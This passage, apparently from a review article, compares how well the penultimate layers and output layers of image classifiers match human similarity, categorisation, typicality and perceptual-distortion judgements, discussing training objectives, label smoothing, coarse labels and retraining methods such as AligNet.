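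Each raw score is the higher of the scores from the last two layers. For ordinary softmax, the higher score almost certainly comes from the logits. With label smoothing, neither layer scored above 45.78%, so the logits must have scored at least five points lower than with ordinary softmax. This fits Müller and colleagues' account, in which label smoothing removes similarity information from the logits.

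The logit penalty has a similar effect in principle. It discourages large positive or negative scores, which leaves less room for the wrong classes to differ, and it produced the second-lowest agreement. But logit normalisation did not lower agreement, although it should also discourage these differences, because they use up part of the logit vector's fixed length that could go to the correct class. Equal scores for the wrong classes are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

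Cosine softmax is even harder to reconcile with any simple explanation based on collapse. Kornblith and colleagues found that every objective that beat ordinary softmax on ImageNet also separated the classes more strongly in the penultimate layer and seemed to reduce the variation within them. Cosine softmax is one of these objectives, yet it matched human judgements best, so greater separation between classes does not by itself make a network less human-like.

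Training with cosines may work well partly because the odd-one-out test also compares pictures by cosine. A network trained this way has to encode all its useful information in the direction of the feature vector, while other networks can encode some of it in the vector's length, which the test ignores. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

The results for cars show that a network can agree better with people while being less useful for new tasks. Cosine softmax lost much of the detail needed to tell car models apart (36.7% against 60.3%) but improved on the triplets. To recognise a car model, a network needs fine differences within a narrow category. Most triplets only require it to place very different objects sensibly, which takes far less detail.

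Reweighting narrows the gaps between the objectives. After Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a full matrix to the penultimate layer, the network with the logit penalty reached 54.21%, ordinary softmax 55.97% and cosine softmax 56.73%. The gap between the logit penalty and softmax shrank from 3.2 points to 1.8, so the penalty had partly rearranged information rather than removed it. Squared error, which trains the network to give every wrong class a score of exactly zero, did worst after reweighting, at 49.87%. It also had by far the worst accuracy on car models, at 15.3%. Much of the information seems to have been lost from that network's penultimate layer.

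### Two training recipes for ResNet

The objective is one part of a training recipe, along with data augmentation, training length and many smaller settings. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two sets of ResNets in three sizes. They credit one set to the original ResNet paper, and the other came from an earlier study of transfer learning by Kornblith and others. The scores below are for the reweighted penultimate layer.

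| Network | Transfer-study set: ImageNet accuracy | Transfer-study set: agreement with people | Other set: ImageNet accuracy | Other set: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.93% | 56.05% | 80.86% | 53.72% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.56% | 55.95% | 81.89% | 52.06% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.29% | 56.04% | 82.28% | 50.74% |

In all three sizes, the more accurate classifier matched human judgements less well. The difference was largest for ResNet-152, where the network with three points higher ImageNet accuracy had 5.3 points lower agreement with human judgements. This more accurate ResNet-152 also fell below AlexNet, which reached 53.84% agreement after reweighting although it classified only 56.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Size made no difference to agreement in the transfer-study set, but in the other set agreement fell as the networks grew.

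Muttenthaler and colleagues list all six as softmax networks, so the comparison does not show which part of the training recipe caused the drop. Two common techniques seem not to be the cause: ResNet-50s trained with AutoAugment, a strong form of data augmentation, or with mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, scored 56.10% and 56.29% respectively after reweighting. Label smoothing is a more likely cause, because many of the most accurate classifiers use it. Test results for "ResNet-152" are of little use without details of how the network was trained.

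### Training on a few broad classes

Mehta and Bonner kept the objective the same and changed the labels. They split the ImageNet pictures at the median along the main directions of variation in a pretrained network's features. Each added direction doubles the number of classes, so using one to six directions gave them two to 64 classes.

With CLIP's features, the first direction separates natural objects from manufactured ones. The second has large cats at one end and fruit on branches at the other. Three directions give eight classes, each with 94,000 to 221,000 pictures. A wolf and a husky will usually share a label, so cross-entropy pulls their features together, whereas standard training pushes them apart. If an eight-class network collapsed completely, it would keep only eight different feature vectors, but these would still reflect distinctions that matter to people.

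Raw agreement with the THINGS data was much higher for a network trained on eight classes than for one trained on the usual 1,000, with rank correlations of 0.576 and 0.392 on 380 object concepts. The networks trained on coarse classes also outscored larger pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv3, which was trained without labels.

Several controls support the claim that the broad categories themselves matter:

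- **Other source networks.** The researchers also made labels from AlexNet, DINOv3 and a vision transformer. Every network trained on these labels beat 1,000-class training, except those trained on two or four classes from DINOv3.
- **Categories from a dictionary.** They replaced each ImageNet class with a broader one from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. These networks beat 1,000-class training from ten classes upwards, though the researchers trained only one network for each number of classes.
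- **Labels from raw pixels.** Splitting the pictures by simple patterns of colour and brightness gave networks that matched brain recordings worse than an untrained network did. A small number of classes is therefore not enough.
- **Compressing the standard network.** Reducing both kinds of network to the same number of main directions did not close the gap in human similarity, just as it did not for brain recordings. A 64-class network matched people better than a 1,000-class one from three directions upwards.

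The coarse networks' advantage over CLIP is tentative because Mehta and Bonner did not test the differences from pretrained models for statistical significance, and they used raw comparisons, without reweighting, in which CLIP does poorly. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' tests, a large version of CLIP matched 46.71% of human choices before reweighting, less than AlexNet, and 60.64% afterward, well above every network trained only on ImageNet. The coarse networks may arrange pictures more like people do without containing more of the relevant information than CLIP.

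### Do narrow labels spoil the last layers?

Mehta and Bonner's results clearly support the view that narrow labels make a network's features less human-like, but they are weaker evidence about where in the network this happens. The researchers could choose any of seven hidden layers in their AlexNet-style networks, so the best one was not necessarily the penultimate layer. One of the three 1,000-class copies had a later best layer than the other two, so the best layer in those two must have come before the penultimate one. We would expect this if training on narrow labels harms the end of the network most.

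However, Mehta and Bonner trained all their networks with label smoothing (α = 0.1). In the 1,000-class network, label smoothing pushes the scores of the 999 wrong classes towards being equal, which works against the similarities between kinds of object that THINGS measures. In the eight-class network, it can only even out the differences between eight broad groups. Some of the harm they attribute to narrow labels may therefore come from combining narrow labels with label smoothing.

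Label smoothing probably does not explain the whole difference. The coarse networks also outscored the standard pretrained AlexNet and VGG16, whose designs predate label smoothing, but those networks differ from the coarse ones in other ways, so this comparison is not a direct test. Retraining the 8-class and 1,000-class networks with hard targets would show how much each factor contributes. Including the logits would also show whether broad labels change which of the last two layers matches people better.

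It is also unclear how much of the advantage would remain after reweighting. Mehta and Bonner fitted linear weights to predict activity in the human ventral visual stream, the part of the brain that recognises objects. With these weights, networks trained on eight classes came close to the 1,000-class network and those trained on 32 classes matched it, but neither showed the clear lead that both have in matching human similarity judgements without reweighting. Brain activity is a different target from similarity judgements, but the result suggests that a network trained on narrow labels may still contain most of the useful information, arranged in a less human-like way.

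## Predicting how people categorise images

A classifier's output layer assigns pictures to categories, so one would expect it to predict people's categories better than any hidden layer. If 60% of people call a blurry photograph a dog and 40% call it a cat, softmax probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 match their choices exactly. The penultimate layer's features aren't category probabilities, so researchers need a rule that turns them into categories before they can predict people's choices. Psychologists have long argued about which rule people use.

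### Prototypes, exemplars and decision bounds

According to prototype models, people compare a new object with the average member of each category. With a network's features, the prototype *μ* of a category is the average feature vector of its pictures. The distance from a new picture with features *h* to the prototype is

*d*(*h*, *μ*) = Σₖ *c*ₖ(*h*ₖ − *μ*ₖ)²,

where *c*ₖ is the weight of feature *k*. The picture's similarity to category *C* falls exponentially with this distance, *S*(*h*, *C*) = exp(−*d*(*h*, *μ*)), and a choice rule turns the similarities into probabilities:

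*p*(*C*) = *S*(*h*, *C*)ᵞ / (the sum of *S*ᵞ over all categories).

If γ is 0, the model guesses at random. The larger γ is, the more reliably it chooses the nearest category.

Suppose the toy network's three photographs are the prototypes for "wolf" (4, 2, 0), "husky" (4, 0, 0) and "truck" (0, 0, 4), and all weights are 1. A new photograph with features (4, 1.5, 0) has a distance of 0.25 from the wolf prototype and 2.25 from the husky prototype. With γ = 1, the model predicts that 88% of people will say "wolf", 12% "husky" and almost nobody "truck".

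Exemplar models assume that people remember individual members of a category and add up a new object's similarity to each of them:

*S*(*h*, *C*) = Σₓ exp(−β*d*(*h*, *x*)),

where *x* runs over the remembered members and β controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The two models disagree most about scattered categories. If a category has two members, at 0 and 4 on a single feature, its prototype lies at 2. A new object at 4 then has a similarity of only 0.02 to the prototype, but 1.0 to the exemplars (with β = 1). There are also compromises. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) describes one called SUSTAIN, which usually stores a few clusters per category.

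A decision-bound model divides the feature space with boundaries. In the linear version, each category has a score *w* · *h* + *b*, which rises as a picture lies further on the category's side of the boundary. Logits have the same formula, so the output layer of a classifier is a decision-bound model fitted to the training labels.

Prototype models are closer to the output layer than they look. If all features have the same weight, the exponent in the choice rule is

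−γ|*h* − *μ*|² = −γ|*h*|² + 2γ*μ* · *h* − γ|*μ*|².

The first term is the same for every category, so it cancels out, leaving a logit with class weights 2γ*μ* and a constant −γ|*μ*|². For choosing between categories, the prototype model is therefore a final layer whose class weights must point along the category averages. After neural collapse, it would make nearly the same choices as the network's own final layer. Comparing a network's softmax probabilities with a prototype model on its penultimate features thus mostly compares two ways of weighting the same features.

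### Human choices for 10,000 pictures

Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths made this comparison on a large scale in *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (2020). They used the CIFAR-10 test pictures, which are only 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Online participants saw enlarged versions and clicked on one of the ten labels as quickly and accurately as they could. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 choices by 2,570 people, about 50 choices per picture. Participants chose the official label 95% of the time on average and agreed unanimously on about a third of the pictures. They most often confused cats with dogs, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks.

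The researchers took features from two networks, a small version of AlexNet and a 40-layer DenseNet, which classified 82% and 93% of the test pictures correctly. Both were trained on CIFAR-10 rather than ImageNet, so they had the same ten categories as the participants. This gives the output layer an unusually good chance of matching human judgements, since an ImageNet network has no single logit for "dog".

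*Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (2019), a preprint of the same work, specifies the layer. The features came from each network's last pooling layer, which feeds the classification step and has 1,024 units in AlexNet and 456 in DenseNet. The prototypes were simply the averages of these features for each class. The researchers then fitted the remaining parameters to the human choices:

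| Model | Fitted to human choices | Fitted numbers for DenseNet | Compared with softmax probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic prototype | γ | 1 | Worse |
| Linear prototype | γ and one weight per feature | 457 | Better |
| Quadratic prototype | γ and one weight per feature for each class | 4,561 | Better |
| Exemplar with attention | γ, β and one weight per feature | 458 | Similar in the preprint, better in the final paper |

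For the baseline, the researchers used the softmax probabilities instead of the similarities in the choice rule. Raising these probabilities to the power γ has the same effect as dividing the logits by a temperature of 1/γ. If they fitted γ for the baseline too, as the formula implies, the network's overconfidence can't explain why the baseline did worse.

The output layer therefore does best only when the hidden features are not reweighted using human data. The classic prototype model, which had no feature weights to fit, did consistently worse than the softmax probabilities. Models that could reweight the features did better. Muttenthaler and colleagues' odd-one-out results for ordinary softmax networks follow the same pattern.

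The improvement came mainly from ambiguous pictures. People largely agreed on about 8,800 of the 10,000 pictures, and the softmax probabilities predicted those answers about as well as the psychological models did. The quadratic prototype and exemplar models did better on the other 1,200. The best prototype model also improved on the baseline by 3% at predicting the second most common human answer. This modest gain may be slightly inflated, because Battleday and colleagues fitted the parameters in five rounds, each leaving out a fifth of the data, but then averaged the five sets and scored them on all the pictures. Each picture had therefore helped determine most of the weights used to predict it.

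The gain also probably doesn't show that people use prototypes. The preprint includes a decision-bound model, which learns the boundaries between classes as the output layer does, but from human choices instead of labels. On both networks' features, it matched people as well as the reweighted prototype models did, so access to human choices seems to have mattered more than the kind of model. *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)*, a 2021 review by the same researchers, concludes that the most successful models of similarity and categorisation are those that can transform a network's features to fit behaviour. In the preprint, the researchers did not reweight the logits to fit human choices, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain required the penultimate layer. With only ten categories, ten logits might have been enough, since Jha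 and colleagues could predict the CIFAR-10 choices from fewer than ten mixtures of a network's features.

The source of the features mattered far more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. Raw pixels, hand-designed features and features from a network trained without labels all predicted people poorly. With features from the two classifiers, prototype models did about as well as exemplar models, although laboratory experiments with simple artificial objects had mostly favoured exemplars. Battleday and colleagues explain this partly by the number of features. In their simulations, exemplar models did better on complicated categories with few features, but not when there were many features and many examples. They also warn that training a classifier arranges its last hidden layer so that simple boundaries separate the classes, which suits prototypes. However, the two kinds of model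 also performed similarly on pixels and hand-designed features, which classifier training had not shaped.

### Training a different output layer

A network's output can also become more human-like without training on human choices. Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, replaced the usual final layer with one that measures distances to learned centres. They used one centre per class for a prototype model, one per training picture for an exemplar model, and intermediate numbers for mixtures. They trained the whole network on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, so the hidden features could adapt to the new layer.

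They scored each network by its cross-entropy with the CIFAR-10H choices, which is lower when the network gives high probabilities to the answers people chose. These are the averages over ten training runs for two networks:

| Final layer | ResNet: error | ResNet: accuracy | All-CNN: error | All-CNN: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 90.3% | 0.78 | 92.3% |
| One prototype per class | 0.72 | 90.3% | 0.55 | 92.3% |
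| Best mixture | 0.72 | 90.4% | 0.45 | 92.5% |
| Exemplars | 0.74 | 90.2% | 0.57 | 92.1% |

The networks classified pictures about equally well, but the new final layers predicted human uncertainty much better. For comparison, a ResNet trained further on human choices reached 0.35 in an earlier study.

Part of this improvement may come from lower confidence. Cross-entropy heavily penalises a network that gives almost no probability to an answer many people chose. For the photograph that 60% call a dog and 40% a cat, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.001 give an error of 2.8, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.0, even though both networks rank the answers the same way. Singh and colleagues did not report results for the ordinary network with a fitted temperature. That comparison would show whether the new layers represent the categories better or only lower the network's confidence.

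### How typical a picture is

People also judge some members of a category to be better examples than others. Most would call a golden retriever a more typical dog than a hairless Chihuahua. In *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) tested whether ImageNet classifiers reflect these differences. They chose eight everyday ImageNet classes, such as bananas, teapots and pillows, and found 16 new photographs for each. Thirty people rated how well each photograph fitted their idea of the category.

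The researchers took a network's typicality rating from its output for the correct class, either the logit or the softmax probability. They then calculated the rank correlation with the human ratings within each class and averaged over the eight classes:

| Network | Logit | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|
| OverFeat | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| AlexNet | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The human ratings had a reliability of 0.92, and a classifier based on simple hand-designed features reached only 0.28.

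Softmax makes little difference here. A rank correlation within one class depends only on the order of the probabilities, and softmax can change that order only because a picture's probability also depends on its scores for other classes. Psychologists have found such a contrast effect in people, who judge an object less typical of its category if it resembles another. Including contrast did not consistently improve the correlation, although Lake and colleagues note that training may already have built some contrast into the logits.

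They also tested the hidden layers of OverFeat and AlexNet with a prototype model. For each layer, they averaged the features of a class's 1,300 training pictures and measured the cosine distance from this average to each new photograph. Agreement with people rose steadily with depth and reached 0.67 at what they call the top layer, the same as for the softmax probabilities. They probably mean the last hidden layer, since they describe this as an analysis of hidden activations. In the 2021 review, the best prediction instead comes from the final classification layer. Either way, the last hidden layer had no advantage over the output.

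With 16 photographs per class, the correlation for each class is rough. The values vary widely, from 0.84 for coffee mugs to 0.07 for teapots with GoogLeNet. Some disagreements seem to come from the training pictures. People found rectangular bed pillows more typical than decorative couch pillows, while OverFeat ranked them the other way round. ImageNet contains surprisingly few bed pillows. Other disagreements suggest that people compare objects with an ideal rather than an average. People preferred yellow bananas without spots, but OverFeat rated a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly.

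Typicality can also distinguish prototype models from decision-bound models where choices between categories cannot. The term |*h*|² cancels out when people choose a category for one picture, but not when they compare several pictures of the same category, because each picture has its own *h*. The toy network's class weights for "wolf" are (1, 2, −1), so a photograph with the features (4, 6, 0) gets a wolf logit of 16, twice that of the original wolf (4, 2, 0). A decision-bound model therefore rates this photograph as more typical than the original, while a prototype model rates it as less typical because it lies far from the average.

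Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, used this difference to compare the theories. They reanalysed an experiment in which about 30 people saw five pictures of the same category and picked the most and least typical. They kept 785 categories in which all five pictures clearly belonged. The features came from the penultimate layers of five vision transformers, one trained as an ImageNet classifier and the others trained on captions or without labels. Inbar and Golan reduced each set of features to 500 dimensions and fitted a prototype, an exemplar and a decision-bound model to labelled pictures of the same categories, which gave 15 combinations of features and model.

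Each combination was scored by considering all 20 ways of picking a most and a least typical picture, giving a higher probability to a pair of picks when the model's scores for the two pictures differ more in the right direction. Guessing would match both of a person's picks 5% of the time, and the noise ceiling was 32.75%. The prototype model on the ImageNet classifier's features did best, at 15.3%, a little over a third of the way from guessing to the ceiling. However, its lead over the alternatives was not consistently significant.

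The decision-bound model was clearly the best at classifying pictures, but not at predicting typicality. It is effectively a new output layer trained on the same features, so this result suggests fairly directly that a score can be good for classifying pictures without being good for predicting typicality. The result doesn't show that prototype theory is right. When Inbar and Golan simulated participants who followed one of the 15 models, only that model reached the noise ceiling, so the models make different predictions, but none describes people well enough to clearly outperform the others. Reweighting the features did not help with new pictures, possibly because the experiment had only one set of five pictures per category.

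### Animals seen for a twentieth of a second

In the experiments so far, late layers or the output did best. Eberhardt, Cader and Serre (2016), in *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?*, found that an earlier layer matched people best when they had very little time. Their main experiment used 1,800 greyscale ImageNet pictures, half showing animals and the rest showing artificial objects or natural scenes. The 204 participants saw each picture for 50 milliseconds and had to press a key within 500 milliseconds to say whether it contained an animal. They were right 77.4% of the time, not counting the 13.7% of trials in which they missed the deadline.

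For each layer of AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, the researchers trained a linear classifier on 80,000 other ImageNet pictures to separate animals from everything else. They used 4,096 features per layer, chosen at random in the convolutional layers. They measured the layer's confidence as a picture's distance from the classifier's boundary, made negative if the answer was wrong. They then calculated the rank correlation between this confidence and the share of people who had answered correctly.

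Accuracy rose almost linearly with depth, reaching 95.0% in the highest layer of VGG16 and 97.0% after further training on the animal task. In all three networks, agreement with people rose until about 70% of the network's depth and then fell. In the further-trained VGG16, it began to fall after the twelfth of the 16 layers with weights, the second-to-last convolutional layer. The researchers call VGG16's penultimate layer its top layer, so this fall happened within the hidden layers.

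Eberhardt and colleagues suggest that people rely on features of intermediate complexity in rapid categorisation, and that late layers compute more complex ones. They point out that a common estimate for the brain's object-recognition pathway is also about ten layers of processing. Another possible explanation is that late layers are too accurate to make the same mistakes as people who have barely seen the picture.

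A layer can be highly accurate and still correlate well with human judgements. If people correctly classify four pictures 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, and a layer gets all four right with confidences of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the rank correlation is perfect. Accuracy can cause the fall in correlation only if late layers become confident about the pictures that people find hard, so that the remaining differences in confidence no longer follow human difficulty.

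The pictures on which people and VGG16's top layer disagreed give some support to both explanations. The network did better on snakes, worms, camouflaged animals and objects in unusual settings, which people might well miss in 50 milliseconds. But people did better on simple, iconic pictures, such as a cat looking straight at the camera. If the network differed from the participants only in detecting more, it should have classified those pictures correctly too.

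Other experiments also count against accuracy as the whole explanation:

- Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*, showed people computer-generated objects for 25 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of visual noise that interrupts further processing. When size, position and viewing angle varied most, the deepest of their eight networks outperformed people and also had the most human-like representations.
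- *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) made the task hard for both sides. People who saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds often failed, as networks did, but they failed on different pictures. They seemed to rely more on an object's overall structure, and the networks more on details.
- *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) tested a classifier built on features that resemble an early visual area of the brain. It was much less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures than a fully supervised network, and it matched people's choices and errors better. However, it was also more accurate than comparable networks on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, so its agreement with people did not depend on making more mistakes there.

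These comparisons are between whole networks, so they don't explain why agreement falls between two layers of VGG16. Singer, Karapetian and colleagues (2025) provide evidence about layers in *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior*. They related brain activity for 60 pictures of scenes to how quickly other people categorised them, either as natural or man-made or as a specific type such as "beach". Intermediate network layers accounted for the link between brain activity and response times in both tasks. Response times can vary even when nearly every answer is correct, so the objection about accuracy applies less to this result. Participants saw each scene for half a second, which suggests that intermediate features matter outside very brief viewing. But the result is about the link between brain activity and behaviour, which is less direct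 evidence than a layer's own agreement with people.

### Giving people more time

If late layers agree less with people because people are rushed, giving people more time should increase agreement most for the late layers. Eberhardt and colleagues tested this with 77 other participants and 300 new pictures, using deadlines of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 milliseconds. Participants' accuracy rose from 74% to 84% when the deadline doubled to 1,000 milliseconds, and did not rise further. Agreement with the networks increased slightly, but about equally for intermediate and late layers, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

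This result counts against both the accuracy explanation and the idea that people use deeper features when they have more time to respond. The researchers suggest that the brain may instead reuse the same stages, with signals flowing back from later areas to earlier ones. *SATBench* (2022) supports this general idea. It measured how the accuracy of 148 people on ImageNet pictures rises with response time, and found that networks that can compute for longer on a picture are a promising model of that rise.

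However, the control experiment is weak. The researchers describe the layer results without showing the data, and the pictures still disappeared after 50 milliseconds, so participants had more time to decide but not to look. In the study of unusual poses, people recognised far more rotated objects with unlimited viewing time (98.9%) than after 40 milliseconds. Eberhardt and colleagues' participants also reached only 84% accuracy, still well below the late layers.

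Their reading is still somewhat more likely than the accuracy explanation, at least for quick decisions about broad categories. A better test would make the layers equally accurate, for example by adding noise to the late layers' features until their classifiers make as many errors as those of the intermediate layers. If the late layers then agreed with people as well as the intermediate layers do, their accuracy would explain the fall in agreement. If they still agreed less, the features would be the more likely cause.

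## Which layer fits which kind of similarity

In most of the similarity experiments so far, people compared photographs of different things. Engineers who write software for compressing, sharpening or colouring pictures need a different kind of judgement, about which of two imperfect copies looks more like the original. Training a classifier does little to require that its last layers keep this information, because the correct label for a photograph of a husky stays the same when the photograph is blurred.

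### Distorted copies of one picture

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected about 484,000 judgements of this kind for *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. Online participants saw a 64×64-pixel patch of a photograph with two distorted versions, and chose the one closer to the original. Some versions had noise, blur, shifts or compression errors. Others came from neural networks or from real programs for tasks such as sharpening video. The researchers used small patches so that people would judge how the patches looked rather than what they showed.

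Even so, people can choose what to pay attention to. A red circle is like a red square in color and like a blue circle in shape. The researchers therefore ran a second test that had correct answers. Participants saw the original and one distorted copy for a second each and said whether they were the same. Across many similarity measures, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.93, so the choices in the first test probably reflect more than personal preference.

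To predict these judgements, the researchers turned a network's activations into a distance between two patches. Their measure, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), works as follows:

1. Run the original and the copy through a classifier and record the activations of several convolutional layers (five for AlexNet and VGG).
2. Each position in a layer has one value per filter. Scale this list of values to length 1, separately for each patch.
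3. Subtract one list from the other, and multiply each difference by a weight for that filter.
4. Square the results and add them up.
5. Average over all positions in the layer, then add up the layers.

If *a* and *b* are the scaled activations of the two patches, the distance is

*d* = Σₗ (1/*N*ₗ) Σₚ Σₖ (*w*ₗₖ(*a*ₗₚₖ − *b*ₗₚₖ))²,

where *l* runs over the layers, *p* over the *N*ₗ positions in a layer and *k* over its filters.

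Suppose that at one position, two filters respond to the original with 3 and 4, and to the copy with 4 and 3. Scaling each pair to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). If both weights are 1, the distance at this position is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. This equals 2 × (1 − 0.96), where 0.96 is the cosine of the angle between the two pairs. LPIPS without fitted weights therefore makes a separate cosine comparison at every position, whereas the penultimate layer has a single list of features for the whole picture.

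The score is the share of people who chose the copy with the smaller distance. If four out of five people chose it, the measure scores 80% on that patch. Guessing scores 50% on average.

| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Pixel-by-pixel difference | 63.2% |
| FSIMc, the best older formula | 63.8% |
| Untrained network | 64.3% |
| VGG, no fitted weights | 67.0% |
| AlexNet, no fitted weights | 68.9% |
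| AlexNet, fitted weights | 69.8% |
| One person compared with the others | 73.9% |

The fitted LPIPS weights suggest which layers matter. They cannot be negative, and in AlexNet's first convolutional layer 80% of them were zero. This share fell with every layer, to 28% in the fifth. The later convolutional layers therefore seem to contain more of what people notice, even for noise and blur. The count is only a rough guide, because it ignores how large the other weights are. LPIPS also leaves out the fully connected layers, so it can't be used to compare the penultimate layer with the logits.

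More flexible fitting again generalised less well. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the whole of AlexNet on people's choices, it improved on the kinds of distortion used in training. But on the outputs of real programs, it scored 64.3%, compared with 65.3% for fitted weights and 65.0% for no fitting.

### ImageNet accuracy and distorted pictures

Zhang and colleagues also found that networks with better features for recognising objects tended to match human judgements of distortions better. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) trained 722 networks on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, varying settings such as depth, width and training time. They found that agreement with people rose with ImageNet accuracy at first, but fell as accuracy rose further.

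The best scores came from networks with an accuracy of only 20% to 40%. ResNet-6, a tiny network, agreed with people 69.1% of the time, while ResNet-200 agreed 67.6% of the time. ResNet-50 reached 69.7% after a few passes through the training images, then fell to 68.2% by the end of training. These differences are larger than they look, because an untrained network scores less than ten points below a person.

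Kumar and colleagues also separately scored the four stages of their ResNets, which describe a picture at 16 by 16, 8 by 8, 4 by 4 and 2 by 2 positions. The third stage matched people best at every network depth. A ResNet's penultimate layer is the average of the fourth stage over its positions, so agreement peaked before the last hidden layer. Having only four positions is unlikely to be the whole reason the fourth stage does worse, since averaging each stage's features over all positions before comparing them slightly improved ResNet-6's overall score, to 69.7%.

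Choosing the best stage did not remove the disadvantage of accurate classifiers, because the third stage also matched people less well in deeper networks. Kumar and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Ignoring distortions.** An accurate classifier might barely react to distortions, since they don't change the class. But the gap between its distances to the nearer and the farther copy did not predict agreement with people. In ResNet-200, this gap stayed roughly constant during training while agreement fell.
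- **Too many classes.** Training on random subsets of the ImageNet classes narrowed the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 but did not close it. The remaining classes were as narrow as before, so this test doesn't show what broad labels would do.
- **Badly weighted features.** Fitting linear weights to human choices narrowed the gap from 1.5 points to 0.8.

None of these is sufficient. Stronger label smoothing also lowered the scores of ResNet-50 and ResNet-200, so it seems to hurt performance on this kind of similarity as well as on similarity between objects. The cause of the overall decline is still unknown.

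### Three levels of meaning

When people compare different objects, the best layer is usually one of the last two, as the depth profiles of AlexNet and VGG16 showed. But these comparisons can be broad or narrow. For their 2025 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of odd-one-out answers, called Levels, from 473 people. It has three kinds of triplet, all made from ImageNet photographs:

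- **Coarse:** three pictures from three different categories.
- **Fine:** three pictures from the same category.
- **Class boundary:** two pictures from one category and one from another.

Five people answered each triplet. Median response time was shortest for class-boundary triplets, at 2.0 seconds, and longest for coarse ones, at 3.3 seconds. The table shows how often the penultimate layer of several networks picked the same picture as the majority. Random guessing would match the majority 33.3% of the time.

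| | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 38.4% | 44.3% | 49.8% |
| VGG16 | 40.2% | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.5% | 50.0% | 91.9% |
| ViT-L | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| One person | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

ViT-L and DINOv2 are both vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a grid of small patches. ViT-L is a large model that learned from ImageNet labels, while DINOv2 learned without labels. The last row compares each person with the majority of the other four. A network can score higher than this because the majority answer is more predictable than one person's.

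ViT-L's results are close to what neural collapse would produce, since a fully collapsed network would solve every class-boundary triplet and perform at chance on the rest. The pattern fits what cross-entropy rewards, although ViT-L still scores above chance on fine triplets and the study did not measure collapse.

The similarity measure probably doesn't explain ViT-L's poor match with human judgements. For the triplets, Muttenthaler and colleagues used inner products, which also depend on how strongly a picture activates the layer. But they used correlations between feature vectors for the two experiments in which people arranged pictures on a screen, and ViT-L did no better there. Its rank correlation with human judgements was 0.04 in one experiment and 0.10 in the other.

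A single score for agreement with people would hide these differences between levels. Of the penultimate layers in the table, ViT-L's is the most human-like on class-boundary triplets but the least on coarse triplets. The study did not test the logits on any of the three levels.

### What retraining changed

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tried to repair the coarse level by retraining the networks. They started with SigLIP, a model that had learned from pictures paired with text, and used it as a teacher for the others. The method, AligNet, has four steps:

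1. Fit a linear transformation of the teacher's features to the THINGS answers. This raised its odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%.
2. Use the transformed features to sort the ImageNet pictures into clusters of related things.
3. Make ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and compute how likely the teacher is to choose each picture as the odd one out.
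4. Retrain the other networks to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

As a control, the researchers also retrained networks on the teacher's similarities without the first step, so without any human judgements. For ViT-B, a smaller relative of ViT-L, the results were:

| ViT-B | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
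| Linear transformation fitted to THINGS | 41.0% | 42.7% | 93.3% |
| Retrained without human judgements | 56.2% | 57.0% | 91.7% |
| Retrained with human judgements | 67.7% | 60.0% | 94.0% |

The full method added 32 points on coarse triplets. Retraining without human judgements added 20 of these, so most of the improvement came from imitating a model that had learned from text. Human judgements added the other 12, but only 3 points on fine triplets. This difference makes sense because most THINGS triplets compare very different objects.

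Retraining moved pictures from the same everyday category closer together and pictures from different broad categories further apart. In the original ViT-B, pictures of lizards lay near those of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but after retraining they lay near those of other animals.

Fitting a linear transformation to THINGS, as in a reweighted comparison, made ViT-B less human-like on fine triplets (second row of the table). The same method, applied to seven models, improved agreement with humans on coarse triplets in all seven but lowered it on fine triplets in five, despite a penalty meant to preserve similarity between close neighbours. The lead over the logits that reweighting gives the penultimate layer on THINGS is therefore mainly evidence about coarse similarity. A layer reweighted this way may be a worse choice for fine comparisons, such as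 between two huskies.

### Newer models and line drawings

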